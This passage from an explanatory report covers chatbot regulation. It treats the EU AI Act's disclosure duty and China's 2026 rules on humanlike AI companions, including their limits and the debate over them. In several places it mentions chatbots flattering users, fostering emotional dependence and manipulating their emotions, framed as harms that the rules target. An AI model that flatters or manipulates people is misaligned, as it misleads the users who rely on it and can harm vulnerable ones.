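The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems that talk to people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The Act set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026. It protects people who might mistake a program for a person, for example on a phone line or a dating site. It does less for someone who opens ChatGPT on purpose. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, a reply labelled as AI also swayed people as much as one labelled as human.

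China also regulates the relationship between users and chatbots. In April 2026, five government bodies published interim measures on humanlike AI services, which took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules cover services that simulate a person's traits, thought patterns and communication style to provide ongoing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research. An earlier draft, as described in The Standard's *China issues drafts rules to regulate AI with human like interaction*, covered services that simulated a personality and engaged users emotionally, but did not specify that the interaction had to be ongoing.

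Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI, and must show reminders to people who seem dependent or who have used the service for two hours without a break. They must not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence, or manipulate users' emotions to push them into unreasonable decisions that harm them. Minors are not allowed virtual partners or family members. If a user seems likely to attempt suicide, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. The maximum fine is only 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but the authorities can also order a provider to stop the service.

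The ban on excessive catering is the part most relevant to judging answers, since it in effect bans some kinds of sycophancy. But question answering is excluded, so the ban may not apply where a wrong answer does the most damage. Question answering will also be hard to separate from other uses in practice, since Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT began with a question about pi.

### For and against limiting humanlike design

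Supporters of limits point first to the users least able to protect themselves. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) quotes Wang Zhechen, a psychology researcher at Fudan University, as saying that children and older adults are more prone to emotional attachment because AI is always available, endlessly patient and compliant. It also cites a 2025 survey of over 8,500 Chinese minors in which more than 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, though lonely children may be the most likely to seek out chatbots. Children can't reasonably be expected to correct for a chatbot that adults have designed to be agreeable, and a company that profits from long conversations has little reason to do it for them.

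Governments disagree about how much to leave to users. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares laws in New York and California with China's draft rules. On Xin's account, the American laws let users decide how intimate to become with an AI and intervene only in extreme cases such as self-harm, while China treats users as vulnerable and regulates the AI's design.

One argument against uniform limits on humanlike style is that flattery has a stronger link to harm, and a chatbot can flatter without sounding human. Experiments on humanlike style have found effects that vary with the task and perhaps the country, and in one of them the plainest chatbot was the most persuasive. A law that removed names, voices and warmth would take away things that many people enjoy, and it might not help them judge answers any better.

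Limits can also deprive people of more than lawmakers intend. Days before China's rules took effect, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen announced that they would withdraw the feature that let users create their own agents. Tencent had already removed a similar one. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that users protested at losing their chat histories. People had used the feature to create tutors and assistants as well as companions, so its removal also ended some uses that the rules exempt. Doubao attributed its decision to product adjustments, but the timing suggests that it was easier to withdraw the whole feature than to separate companions from other agents.

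Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, want more precise regulation. They criticise the measures for loose definitions and for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They would also consider users' mental condition. A healthy 70-year-old may need less protection than a 40-year-old in the middle of a breakdown. But a provider can learn about someone's mental condition only by asking or by monitoring what they write, so more precise protection would require closer surveillance of people's most private conversations.
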